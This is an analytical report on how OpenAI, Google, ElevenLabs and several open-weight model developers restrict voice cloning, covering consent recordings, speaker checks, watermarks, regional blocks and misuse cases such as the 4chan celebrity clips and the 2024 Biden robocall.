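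Such a list is harder to run than it sounds, because software has to compare every new voice with every voice on the list. Alania-2's speaker check wrongly matched 0.45% of pairs from different people. Suppose a no-go list held 200 voices and each comparison went wrong independently at that rate. The chance that an ordinary speaker would get past all 200 comparisons would be

0.9955²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41

so the service would turn away about 59% of legitimate speakers. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% would bring wrongful refusals down to about 2%. The stricter threshold needed for that would let more real imitations through. OpenAI could send matches to a human reviewer instead of refusing them automatically, which is practical for a few hundred business customers and much less so for the general public.

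### Voices made from a description

OpenAI now applies different rules to voices made without a recording. Since 16 October 2026, any API customer has been able to describe a voice in words and have GPT-Live speak in it, a feature called prompt-to-voice. The description can cover qualities such as accent, apparent age, pitch, raspiness and pace. Creating a voice is free, and each organisation can make up to 100, including voices its app creates for its own customers. Organisations don't need to provide a consent recording or talk to the sales team.

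OpenAI doesn't state why it requires approval for recordings but not for descriptions, though the reason is fairly clear. A described voice copies no recording, so there is no speaker whose consent the company could ask for. A fraudster who wants to sound like a victim's daughter would get little help from requesting a young woman with a smooth voice and a medium pace. The approval requirement therefore applies where the risk of impersonating private people is greatest.

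The division works less well for famous voices. OpenAI forbids children's voices and tells customers not to ask for a voice that imitates a named person, public figure or fictional character. But a user could describe a celebrity's accent, pitch and rasp without giving the name, then keep the closest of many attempts. The guide describes no check of the finished voice against those of prominent people. The no-go list OpenAI proposed in 2024 would have provided one, since it was meant to work by comparing how voices sounded. Without such a check, prompt-to-voice could lead to another dispute like the one over Sky, but with a generated voice that no actress could say was her own.

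As with swatting, many frauds don't need a familiar voice, so OpenAI's approval process for recordings does nothing to prevent them. On 2 November 2026, 17 days after it released prompt-to-voice, OpenAI let all organisations use GPT-Live to make outgoing phone calls, according to its changelog, so any of them can now design a voice and have the model call people with it. Customers must tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated, and since 31 July OpenAI has added an audio watermark to supported GPT-Live audio. OpenAI's watermark detector is open to the public, unlike Microsoft's, but the person who answers the phone would still need to record the call and have a reason to check it. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the watermark survives a telephone line.

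## Google: from withheld research to voice replication in the Gemini API

OpenAI still limits voices made from recordings to eligible customers. Google went further on 23 September 2026, when it added voice cloning, which it calls voice replication, to the Gemini API. In 2022 and 2023, Google had described two voice-copying research models without releasing them, and mentioned its AI Principles both times. It rewrote those principles in February 2025. The products Google launched in between don't fit well with the explanation that looser principles led to a looser release policy.

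### AudioLM and SoundStorm

AudioLM, which Google described in 2022, can take three seconds of someone speaking and generate more speech in the same voice, making up the words. Google trained it without text, so a user could not choose what the voice said, which made it a poor tool for fraud. But the audio was convincing. Listeners asked to distinguish it from real speech were right 51.2% of the time, close to chance.

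Google published a paper and samples for AudioLM, called the model research, and said it had no plans to release it more widely. It mentioned its AI Principles in connection with a classifier it had trained to recognise AudioLM's output, which was right 98.6% of the time, rather than with its release plans. Google researchers had used the principles in the same way in 2018, as a reason to test whether software could detect fakes made by their voice-cloning system.

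SoundStorm followed in 2023 and was much faster, producing 30 seconds of audio in half a second on one of Google's chips. Combined with a second Google model that handled text, it could read a script aloud in a voice copied from a short sample. The researchers warned that people could use such a system to impersonate others and get past voice checks. They reported that the AudioLM classifier still worked on SoundStorm's output, and said they planned to explore audio watermarks so that any product would follow Google's principles.

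That last statement is useful evidence because it mentions a safeguard three years before Gemini could copy a voice. It constrained Google little, though, since Google could have explored watermarks and then sold voice cloning without them. Google also gave up little by withholding the two models, as neither was a product.

### From preset voices to copied ones

| Date | Release | Who could copy a voice |
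|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AudioLM paper and samples | Nobody outside Google |
| 2023 | SoundStorm paper and samples | Nobody outside Google |
| April 2025 | Instant Custom Voice, in Google Cloud | Approved customers |
| May 2025 | First Gemini text-to-speech models | Nobody, since the voices were preset |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Nobody, since the voices were preset |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS | Developers outside the excluded regions, with a consent recording |

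Instant Custom Voice, Google's first quick cloning service for customers, needed about ten seconds of speech. Google restricted it for safety reasons to customers on an approved list, and businesses had to ask the sales team to be added. The speaker also had to read a consent statement, which Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* gives in each supported language. The English version is identical to OpenAI's except for the company name.

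A voice recorded in American English can also speak German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The consent statement doesn't mention this, so an actor could agree without realising that the customer might stop hiring the actors who used to record the other languages.

Google developed the Gemini speech models separately and at first offered only preset voices. *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities* (Solovyev, 2025) announced versions in December 2025 that followed instructions about tone and pace more closely. *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (Meshram and Gubin, 2026) introduced a model in April 2026 that spoke more than 70 languages and accepted stage directions mid-sentence. Neither release let users supply a voice of their own.

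The Decoder's *Google appears to be preparing voice cloning for Gemini 3 Flash*, from January 2026, describes a hidden "Create Your Voice" option in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. Clicking it opened a window for recording and uploading audio, but the feature did not work yet. Google therefore had at least part of a voice-cloning interface about eight months before it offered the service. It may have spent that time on safeguards or on getting the feature to work.

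*Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) presents the September models as Google's most expressive yet. According to *Gemini 3.8* (Loupia, 2026), the number of ready-made voices grew from 30 to more than 2,000. Users can also copy a real voice from a 30-second sample or create a new one by describing it in words, which OpenAI's customers could also do a few weeks later.

### Who can copy a voice, and where

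Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, its general developer guide, lists voice replication and preset voices among four ways to get a voice. Developers can use replication in AI Studio or through the API. The guide doesn't mention an application form, contact with the sales team or a list of permitted uses, so an ordinary developer account appears to be enough. News reports described replication as a feature of Flash TTS, but the guide also lists it for the cheaper Flash-Lite and recommends that model for "reliable voice replication".

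Access depends more on location than on account type. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, reports that Google blocks replication in AI Studio in several regions, including the UK, the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), India, Texas and Illinois. About two billion people live in those places. Keverenge mentions the block only for AI Studio, so it is unclear whether developers there can use replication through the API, though Loupia describes Europe as excluded from the feature altogether.

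Texas and Illinois are the easiest to explain because both have biometric data laws that cover voiceprints, and Illinois lets individuals sue. In May 2025 Texas announced that Google would pay $1.375 billion to settle claims that included collecting residents' voiceprints without consent. A few months later Google kept an unrelated feature out of the same two states. It lets people edit pictures in Google Photos by typing or speaking a request, and does not copy voices. Android Authority (2025) suggested biometric law as the reason, and PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos* (2025) reports that Google would not say.

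Speaker verification, one of the safeguards on replication, may add to the legal risk because a court might regard the vectors that the software computes as voiceprints. A company that skipped the check would avoid this added risk.

Europe's exclusion is less informative, because Google also withholds products unrelated to cloning there. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) reports that Gemini Spark, an AI assistant, reached more than 160 countries in July but not the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google gave no reason for that either. Neither comparison explains why India is on the list.

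The regional blocks do little to prevent impersonation. They apply to the person using the software, so someone in Ohio can still submit a recording of someone in Illinois, with the same consent check as for any other voice, and send the finished audio anywhere. Google would have had little reason to treat Illinois differently from Ohio if it had drawn up the list to prevent fraud, but a very good reason if it was worried about lawsuits.

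### What the safeguards can show

*Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) describes four safeguards that Google applies to copied voices: a spoken consent recording, a check that its speaker matches the reference sample, and two ways of marking the finished audio. The first marking is SynthID, Google's own watermark, which all of its Gemini audio models use. Google also adds content credentials to copied voices. These are signed information about where a file came from, and they follow a standard from C2PA, an industry coalition.

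| Safeguard | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Consent recording | A recording of the consent statement exists in some voice | That a person spoke it for this customer, or agreed to a particular use |
| Speaker match | The two recordings sound like the same person | That both recordings are genuine |
| SynthID watermark | A Google model generated the audio | Whether the speaker agreed, or whether audio without the mark is real |
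| C2PA credentials | Where an intact file came from | Anything, once somebody has removed them |

Google requires a consent recording from the owner of the voice, which is a stricter rule than its announcement suggests. In the announcement, quoted in *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground* (Willison, 2026), Google offers to copy your own voice "or a voice you have the rights to use". But an audiobook publisher that had the rights to a dead narrator's recordings could not honestly use the feature, because the narrator could not record consent.

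A consent recording also creates a new risk for the speaker. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* points out that some systems can clone a voice from a single sentence, including the consent sentence itself. Google Cloud's English statement takes about eight seconds to read, and Microsoft's first VALL-E needed only three seconds of speech to clone a voice. Anyone who obtained the recording could therefore use it to copy the voice with another company's software, or submit it to Google again.

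Hugging Face recommends recording the speaker directly from a microphone, with no option to upload a file, and naming the model in the consent sentence. The first recommendation is difficult to follow with an API because Google, like Microsoft, receives the recording as a file.

A good voice clone could pass Google's speaker match, as it could Microsoft's, and Google's general guide gives no error rates for the check. An outsider may not be able to tell from a company's documentation whether such a check is running. Speechify, which also sells synthetic voices, already had an error code for consent recordings in the wrong voice, but according to its *API* notes, the code did not fire until the company began rejecting such recordings in August 2026.

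Google lets each project store 200 voices, counting both copied and described ones, while OpenAI allows an organisation 20 copied voices. Google's *Voice replication* also describes "stateless client keys", which developers keep on their own systems. These keys expire after seven days, and the general guide lists no limit on their number. An app could use them to let thousands of people clone their own voices, though each person would still need to provide a consent recording. In 2024, OpenAI forbade its partners to build this kind of tool.

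Stored voices last longer, but Google deletes any that go unused for a year. This is sensible for most customers because it stops forgotten copies of people's voices from accumulating. It could be a serious problem for someone who records their voice after a diagnosis and only needs it two years later. By then they may be unable to read the consent statement, which they would have to do to replace the deleted copy. To keep the original, they would need to know about the rule and use the voice occasionally.

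Meshram and Gubin write that SynthID allows "reliable detection" of AI-generated audio, but they give no figure. Google has said elsewhere that it designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Telephone calls are a harder test, and Google's guide includes settings for them. By default the models produce 384,000 bits of audio per second (24,000 samples of 16 bits each). A developer can instead request the format used on North American phone lines, which has 64,000 bits per second (8,000 samples of 8 bits each).

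The telephone version therefore has a sixth of the data. It also loses every sound above 4,000 hertz, including any part of the watermark in that range, because a digital recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate. The rest of the watermark might be enough for detection, but Google doesn't say in its announcements whether it is. This matters because a cloned voice can do some of the worst harm in phone calls.

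C2PA credentials are easier to lose because they are stored alongside the sound, not in it. If someone plays a clip aloud and records it, the new recording won't have them. When a developer streams speech as the model generates it, the API by default returns raw audio without a file header, which leaves no obvious place to embed the credentials. The guide also recommends raw audio to developers who want to join clips of two copied voices into a conversation. Google might send the credentials separately, but the guide doesn't describe how. The credentials are most useful to an honest publisher who wants to show where a file came from.

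### Whether the new principles explain the release

Google's 2018 AI Principles set out seven objectives and listed applications the company would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, uses that violate international law and human rights, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list and put the rest under three headings: innovation, responsible development and collaboration. In the new text, Google still promises human oversight, due diligence and efforts to limit harmful outcomes, but no longer names any applications it will not pursue.

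Most of the deleted list was irrelevant to speech. Only the item about overall harm could have covered voice cloning, and it allowed technologies whose benefits Google believed substantially outweighed their risks, if Google added suitable safeguards. Google could have argued that a service with a consent check and a watermark met those conditions. While the old principles were in force, Google was already selling businesses custom voices built from actors' studio recordings. The old text would probably have allowed the September 2026 release as well.

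The dates also don't support the idea that the revision removed an obstacle. Two months after the revision, Google announced Instant Custom Voice but limited it to approved customers. It then launched Gemini speech models without voice replication in May 2025, December 2025 and April 2026. More than 19 months passed between the new principles and the wider release. There is no public sign that the less specific principles made it easier for someone inside Google to argue for that release, though they may have.

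Better safeguards only partly explain why Google released voice replication, because it had most of them earlier. It required consent statements in 2025 and was watermarking all speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS by April 2026. Google may have been waiting for the content credentials, and perhaps for the speaker match.

A change in the technology fits the timing better. According to the developer guide, Google trained the 3.8 models to "anchor on the audio reference first". Developers had often steered earlier models with long written descriptions of a character, which the guide warns make the voice drift. Once a model takes its voice mainly from audio, replacing Google's audio with a customer's is a fairly small change. OpenAI had such a model, Voice Engine, in 2023 but chose not to let most customers use it with their own audio.

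Google also had commercial reasons to take it. The company is marketing the 3.8 models for audiobooks, dubbing and voice agents, and customers in those businesses often want a particular person's voice. Rivals such as ElevenLabs had offered cloning to the public for years, while Google's own Gemini models lacked it. Google and ElevenLabs were competing closely. Keverenge reports that Flash TTS came first overall on the speech company Hume AI's test of designed voices, but ElevenLabs still scored higher for individual voice quality and human-like variation.

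Competition may have influenced the principles too. When James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, announced the revision, they wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI. If that competition led Google both to loosen its principles and to sell more capable products, the principles could have changed first without affecting what Google sold.

A commitment to prevent misuse explains the consent check better than it explains any other part of the release. Google requires the check even in places with no law specifically about voice cloning, and it makes the product less convenient for paying customers. Wanting to run a single product everywhere is a weaker explanation for Google than for most companies, since Google already varies replication by region and could have dropped the check wherever the law allowed. But Microsoft, OpenAI and Speechify also require consent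 recordings, so Google may simply have followed normal industry practice.

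## ElevenLabs: public release first, restrictions after misuse

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all set conditions on voice cloning before they sold it. ElevenLabs, a start-up that competes with all three, opened cloning to the public and added most of its conditions after people had misused it. The causes of its restrictions are easier to identify, because two of the main restrictions came within weeks of a widely reported incident.

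### The first ten days

Vice reported that Piotr Dąbkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, formerly of the data company Palantir, founded ElevenLabs. On 23 January 2023 the company announced $2 million in funding and a public test version of its software, according to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*. Anyone could sign up, upload about a minute of clean speech and receive a clone of the speaker's voice.

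Six days later, users of the message board 4chan were posting clips of celebrities' cloned voices. In one, a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. Vice could not prove that ElevenLabs' software had made every clip, but one post containing many of them linked to the software. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reports that many other posts named the company. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) describes a "complete lack of safeguards". The Verge's reporters cloned President Biden's voice and had it announce an invasion of Russia.

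On Monday 30 January, ElevenLabs tweeted about a "crazy weekend" and listed possible remedies, which International Business Times quotes. The company said it could require payment details or full proof of identity, have users read out a set text to show that a voice was theirs, or close the cloning tool and check every request by hand. By Wednesday it had announced that it would remove free users' access to cloning, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and launch a tool for detecting AI-generated audio.

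ElevenLabs had therefore chosen one of the options on its list that was least expensive for the company. Payment details help identify a customer afterwards, but the price deters few people. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, found in May that cloning services rarely cost more than $5 a month. Charging for cloning also brought in money, so this restriction is weak evidence of what ElevenLabs would give up for safety.

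| Date | Preceding event | What ElevenLabs did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2023 | None | Opened cloning to the public |
| 1 February 2023 | Celebrity clips on 4chan | Announced an end to free cloning, plus bans and a detection tool |
| About July 2023 | No new incident reported | Opened professional cloning with a live voice check |
| January 2024 | Biden robocall | Suspended the account responsible |
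| February 2024 | Biden robocall | Added a no-go voice list |
| June 2026 | No specific incident reported | Added Google's SynthID watermark |

The detection tool was working by January 2024, when an outside company used it to investigate the robocall.

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Biden's voice. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the voice used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey". It then discouraged people from voting in the primary. Gizmodo quotes it as saying "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The FCC (2024), the US communications regulator, said the calls also showed a false caller ID.

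Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the calls. The law firm Perkins Coie says he acted without Phillips's knowledge. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to a Verge article carried by techyes. The magician said he had not known what the recording was for. Kramer said he wanted to send a message about AI in elections.

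Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, traced the recording to a likely source within days. Balasubramaniyan (2024) explains in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* that the company took a 39-second clip, filtered out silence and noise, and reduced it to telephone quality. It then scored 155 quarter-second segments from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (real). The scores fell below Pindrop's threshold of 0.3 after two seconds and stayed there.

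To identify the software, Pindrop turned the audio into a vector it calls a "fakeprint". This is similar to a speaker encoder's vector, but it captures traces left by speech software rather than the characteristics of a person's voice. Pindrop compared the fakeprint with data from 122 speech systems and found a 99% likelihood that the clip came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. ElevenLabs' own detection tool gave an 84% probability that the clip was made with its software.

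Neither result could identify the customer, which required a search of ElevenLabs' records. Fortune (2024) reported on 27 January, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the company had traced the audio to an account and suspended it. ElevenLabs could do this because it hosts the model. But the suspension came after voters had received the calls, and the charge for cloning had not deterred a magician who was earning $150 for the job.

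In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for breaking the Truth in Caller ID Act (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024), so the legal violation was the false number, not the cloned voice. The agency ruled against AI voices in robocalls only after Kramer's calls. It also fined Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, after proposing a $2 million penalty. Grand juries in four New Hampshire counties indicted Kramer on 26 counts, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The FCC took no action against ElevenLabs over the calls.

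In February 2024 ElevenLabs introduced its no-go voice list, which at first covered candidates for president or prime minister in the US and UK. The company already prohibited cloning private people without consent and any impersonation meant to cause harm, according to GZERO Media, but Fortune reports that its rules had allowed some clones of public figures. The list therefore changed the company's policy, but the technical block was weak at first. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes how reporters got past it and cloned Biden's voice again.

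### What ElevenLabs requires in 2026

ElevenLabs offers instant clones, which are a form of zero-shot cloning, and professional clones, for which it trains the model further on one person's recordings.

| | Instant clone | Professional clone |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | At least 10 seconds; 1 to 2 minutes recommended | At least 30 minutes recommended, ideally 2 to 3 hours |
| Waiting time | Almost none | Usually 3 to 6 hours |
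| Whose voice | Anyone's, if the user has the right and the person's consent | Only the user's own |
| Proof | The user's confirmation | A live reading that matches the recordings |

ElevenLabs' guide *Instant Voice Cloning* tells users to upload audio, name the voice and confirm that they have "the right and consent" to clone it, but includes no voice check. *Voice cloning*, the company's more technical explanation, says instead that both instant and professional clones include one. The company's main safety page mentions verification only for professional clones, so the guide is probably right. A customer who read only the technical explanation would think the service was better protected than it probably is.

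ElevenLabs forbids users to make a professional clone of someone else's voice, even with that person's permission. An actor who wants a studio to use their voice must create the clone on their own account and share it with the studio. This gives the actor more control than Microsoft's or OpenAI's procedure, in which the business makes the clone and the actor only records consent.

According to ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning*, users who fail the voice check should wait 24 hours or contact support. ElevenLabs admits that the check can show only that the requester was "present and actively participating", not that the uploaded recordings are theirs.

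The stricter check applies to clones that an ordinary impostor would already find harder to make. A fraudster can easily find a minute of a private person's speech online but may struggle to find half an hour, so a check on instant clones would probably prevent more fraud.

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated on 9 October 2026, counts an attempted violation as a violation and requires government bodies to get written approval. People can report unauthorised use of their voice, and users can appeal against penalties. The policy also covers copies of the software that customers run on their own equipment by agreement, where misuse is presumably harder for ElevenLabs to detect.

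ElevenLabs' *Safety* says the company vets customers when they sign up, blocks celebrity and other high-risk voices, uses both software and human reviewers to look for abuse, and tests models for possible misuse before release. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found the company's basic protection against unauthorised cloning inadequate. In reply, ElevenLabs cited its customer screening and voice checks and said its list of blocked voices had grown to cover hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update.

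There appears to be no public count of how many accounts ElevenLabs has banned or how many clones it has blocked. ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* says the company publishes the transparency reports that European law requires, but gives no enforcement figures. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell even roughly how many people the company bans each month, or how long a harmful clone stays available.

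In August 2025 ElevenLabs reported that, on unmodified audio, its detection tool catches 80% of ElevenLabs clips (its recall) and that 99% of the clips it flags are from ElevenLabs (its precision). At those rates, in a test of 1,000 ElevenLabs clips and 1,000 others, the tool would catch 800 of the first group and wrongly flag about 8 of the second.

Precision would be much lower if ElevenLabs clips were rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 recordings came from ElevenLabs, the same error rates would produce 800 correct detections and about 800 false alarms. A journalist checking one suspicious clip would have other evidence to consider, but a phone company screening every call would not.

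Sood (2026), in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*, reports that ElevenLabs added Google's watermark in June 2026. By then the company had been selling cloned speech for more than three years, so older clips will not carry the watermark.

### Whether the principles came first

On its safety page in August 2025, ElevenLabs named three principles: moderation, accountability and provenance. Most of the measures listed under them had started as responses to misuse or as promises made immediately after it. The no-go list came under moderation; bans and payment details came under accountability; and the detection tool came under provenance. For these measures, the principles seem to describe what the company had already done.

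Traceability is an exception. ElevenLabs said in January 2023 that it could trace any clip to the user who made it, so it had presumably built that ability before the beta or very soon after. But tracing helps only after someone has made a harmful clip, and the company had not used it to justify any limit on who could clone a voice.

The voice check on professional clones is better evidence that ElevenLabs could act in advance. ElevenLabs' *Create a Perfect Digital Copy of Your Voice* announced the public launch of that service with the check already in place. Users had ten seconds to read an unfamiliar text aloud, and software compared their voice with the uploaded recordings. After five failures, they had to ask a person to verify their voice. The company had considered having users read a set text after the 4chan clips, so it applied a lesson from one product to the next before the new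 one was misused. It did so even though the rule turns away customers who want to clone another person's voice to the same standard.

ElevenLabs' restrictions for the 2024 elections went beyond candidates' voices. *An update on our preparation for elections* bans all use of the company's tools for political campaigning, which excludes lawful and potentially profitable customers. Fear of bad publicity could explain the ban just as well as principle. ElevenLabs had just reached a valuation of $1.1 billion in the week of the robocall, and its investors would not have welcomed another faked recording of a president.

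ElevenLabs' wording on bans has become milder. In 2025 the company wrote that it would "permanently ban users who violate our policies". By November 2026 it threatened enforcement for violations generally, with bans for "persistent or serious violators". The new wording may just describe the company's existing practice more accurately, and a permanent ban for a small first mistake would be harsh. Without enforcement figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the practice changed too.

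### The case for broad access

ElevenLabs argues that open access lets millions of people make books, lessons and other material available in forms and languages that would otherwise be too expensive. In a magazine feature reposted by reallyducksoup (2024), Staniszewski compared the company's aim to the Babel fish, a fictional creature that translates any speech instantly. The company also points to people who have lost the ability to speak through illness or accident.

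The weak check on instant clones helps those people. With ElevenLabs, OpenAI's patient in Rhode Island or a relative could upload her old school video and confirm that she agreed, without her having to read a consent sentence or go through a sales department.

Critics accept the benefit but say it doesn't require letting anyone clone any voice on their word alone. Balasubramaniyan asked cloning services to make sure that consent comes from a living person. Hugging Face has proposed a "voice consent gate", which prevents a model from copying a voice until the speaker agrees aloud. Resemble AI, a former competitor in voice generation, says it required explicit consent and speaker verification for every clone. This claim comes from the company itself, which now works only on detection, but it suggests that a start-up could sell cloning with these checks from the beginning.

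People who can no longer speak would need another way to be verified. ElevenLabs' support staff already help people who fail the check for professional clones, and could review medical cases similarly. That would take staff time and delay some patients, but it still seems better than removing the check for every user, since people without speech must be a small minority of the company's millions of customers.

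### Learning from public use

The best argument for ElevenLabs' approach is that no laboratory can predict everything the public will do, but a company that hosts its own model can see how people use it and change the rules quickly. ElevenLabs announced its first restrictions two days after acknowledging the misuse, while OpenAI spent 21 months after its planned launch preparing custom voices for a wider group. During those months, honest users had to use other services, and determined fraudsters could too, which limits how much OpenAI's caution improved safety.

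This argument holds for misuse that no one could foresee, but the 4chan clips and the robocall were both foreseeable. In 2019 the Toronto start-up Dessa withheld the model behind its imitation of Joe Rogan, warning of political impersonation. Rogan's voice was later among those imitated on 4chan. The Verge then showed publicly that ElevenLabs' software could imitate Biden, nearly a year before the robocall. ElevenLabs could have learned from these cases, before a real election, that it should block candidates' voices.

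The January 2023 launch wasn't much of a staged release either. ElevenLabs gave everyone access to cloning at once, then removed some of it. At first, it could have offered the public preset voices and let people clone only their own, using the live check it introduced about six months later. It would have learned nearly as much about ordinary customers, with far less risk to non-customers.

Much of the harm fell on people who had not joined a beta test, including Watson and the voters who answered their phones. ElevenLabs gained users and information from the same period, and its users had chosen to take part. Companies often improve products after release, and buyers can usually return a faulty one, but a person whose voice somebody has cloned may not know that the service exists.

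In October 2026, the Malayalam-language Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported Staniszewski's view that companies should pause or slow the deployment of technology they find to be unsafe. That is a stricter standard than ElevenLabs followed in January 2023, when it listed closing the cloning tool as an option but decided to charge for it instead.

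## Open-weight models published without their cloning component

ElevenLabs could tighten its rules after the 4chan clips because it runs its own model, but a developer that lets people download a model has to settle its limits before the first download. Between March 2025 and March 2026, ByteDance, Kyutai, Microsoft and Mistral each published the parts of a speech model that generate audio but withheld the speaker encoder, so users could not add voices of their own. Microsoft did this with VibeVoice-Realtime after people had misused its predecessor. The other three cited no earlier misuse of their models, so their decisions are a better test of whether developers restrain themselves in advance.

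### What users can do with the published part

Voxtral TTS, a speech model from the French company Mistral, depends heavily on one small component, the encoder that processes the reference sample. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encoder divides the sample into 12.5 frames per second and represents each frame with 37 codes. A ten-second sample therefore becomes 125 frames, or 4,625 codes. The main network reads these codes, followed by the text, and predicts codes for the new speech. A decoder then turns the predicted codes into sound.

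The public download includes the main network and the decoder but not the encoder. The decoder only converts codes to sound, so it can't process a new reference sample. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) lists 300 million parameters for the encoder and decoder together and calls the pair symmetric. The encoder therefore probably has about 150 million of the model's 4.1 billion parameters, so Mistral could prevent users from cloning voices by withholding less than 4% of the model.

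Each developer replaces the encoder with preset voices already converted into numbers, as Microsoft did with VibeVoice-Realtime. Users can make those voices read any text on their own computers. With ByteDance's MegaTTS 3, they can also have an English speaker's voice read Chinese and adjust the strength of the accent. They can't submit a recording of themselves or anyone else. According to *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running that model in the vLLM software, anyone who gives the public version a reference sample gets an error message about the missing encoder.

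| | MegaTTS 3 | Kyutai TTS 1.6B | Voxtral TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | March 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use | CC BY-NC 4.0, which does not |
| Stated reason for withholding the encoder | "Security issues" | Preventing abuse and cloning without consent | None |
| How to get another voice | Ask ByteDance to process a clip | Donate a voice or suggest a dataset | Use Mistral's hosted service |

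### ByteDance's MegaTTS 3

*MegaTTS 3* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, February 2025) described the model as a zero-shot system, so copying new voices was central to the research. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, published the weights the next month but left out the encoder used for cloning, citing "security issues" that it did not explain.

Users could request a voice by uploading a clip of up to 24 seconds to a queue, which ByteDance intended mainly for academic datasets. ByteDance would check that the clip was "free from safety issues", run the encoder itself and publish the resulting file. It didn't define a safety issue or mention the speaker's consent. It promised to put the new files in the same public folder as the rest, so a researcher who requested their own voice for an experiment would have made it available to every other user of the model.

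Some users objected to the missing encoder. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a post on the model's discussion page, twpc questioned ByteDance's commitment to open-source principles and argued that outsiders could help find and fix vulnerabilities if they had the whole system. That argument applies less well to voice cloning than to software bugs, which a developer can fix once somebody reports them, because an encoder that copies a stranger's voice is working as designed. twpc's complaint that the restriction limited what people could study is stronger, because researchers need to choose the voices themselves to measure how well MegaTTS 3 copies them or to train a detector on its clones.

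The restriction did not hold, because outsiders later restored cloning to the published model, according to *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*.

ByteDance cited no published principle for its decision, so the decision is hard to connect to one. Chinese law probably does not fully explain it either, because Alibaba works under the same law and released a model with cloning included. ByteDance also sells voice cloning through its cloud business, so it had a commercial reason to keep the feature out of a free download.

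### Kyutai's reversal

Kyutai, a non-profit research laboratory in Paris, explained its decision more fully. In May 2025 it introduced Unmute, a system that lets text-based language models hold spoken conversations. Kyutai (2025) said it would open-source everything within weeks, but would provide the voice-cloning model "in a controlled way". On 3 July it published the speech model with hundreds of preset voices and said it was holding back cloning "to prevent abuse". On the project page, it said more specifically that it wanted to ensure that people's voices "are only cloned consensually".

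Kyutai considered a watermark but instead limited the model to prepared voices. It reasoned that users of an open model can easily switch a watermark off, and reported that in its early experiments, none of the watermarks used by existing speech models survived a simple processing step.

The controlled access promised in May seems to have become a way of adding voices to the public collection. People could suggest openly licensed datasets or donate recordings of themselves. Kyutai received 374 donations between June 2025 and February 2026, and 228 (61%) passed its verification. Donors released their recordings under CC0, which waives their rights so that anyone can use the recordings for any purpose. Under Kyutai's *Privacy Policy*, donors can withdraw their consent at any time, but this can't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

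This arrangement was reasonable for volunteers who wanted to improve an open project but poor for somebody with a failing voice, who would have had to give that voice to the public to use it.

Kyutai also applied its consent principle loosely to the collection. Many of the preset voices come from research datasets, whose speakers did not necessarily agree to cloning. One preset copies the voice of Charles de Gaulle from a recording of his June 1940 appeal to the French. De Gaulle died in 1970, so he could not have agreed to the cloning. In its note on this voice, Kyutai discusses only copyright and assumes that a recording of that age is in the public domain.

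Kyutai then published a smaller English model with cloning included. Its model card lists a likeness score of 74.9%, compared with 80.9% for the main model. Kyutai says the lower score is in line with existing models such as Sesame's CSM, and that the smaller model "thus seems safe" to publish. Kyutai meant the model mainly for scientific comparisons, but a copy of the card shows about 185,000 downloads in one month.

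On 13 January 2026, just over six months after withholding the first encoder, Kyutai released Pocket TTS and advertised it as a model "with voice cloning". The model has only 100 million parameters and runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Kyutai tells users they can clone a voice from any audio sample when they run the model on their own machines.

Pocket TTS restricts cloning differently. To download the version with cloning, users must fill in a form with their contact details and accept the conditions in *pocket-tts*, the model's card, which forbid cloning without "explicit and lawful consent". Kyutai also offers a version without cloning that doesn't require the form. The form might deter careless users, and it gives Kyutai a name to follow up after a complaint, if the name is real, but it doesn't check whether the speaker has consented to being cloned. Others have republished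 the cloning files without the form, which the licence permits, as OpenEnsemble's *Pocket TTS* explains.

Kyutai hasn't said why it changed its mind, and it still withholds the larger model's encoder. It may have wanted to help patients. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* notes that a person with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech, can now save their voice on a laptop and keep the file private. Six weeks after the release, Kyutai published a demo of a conversation assistant for people with ALS.

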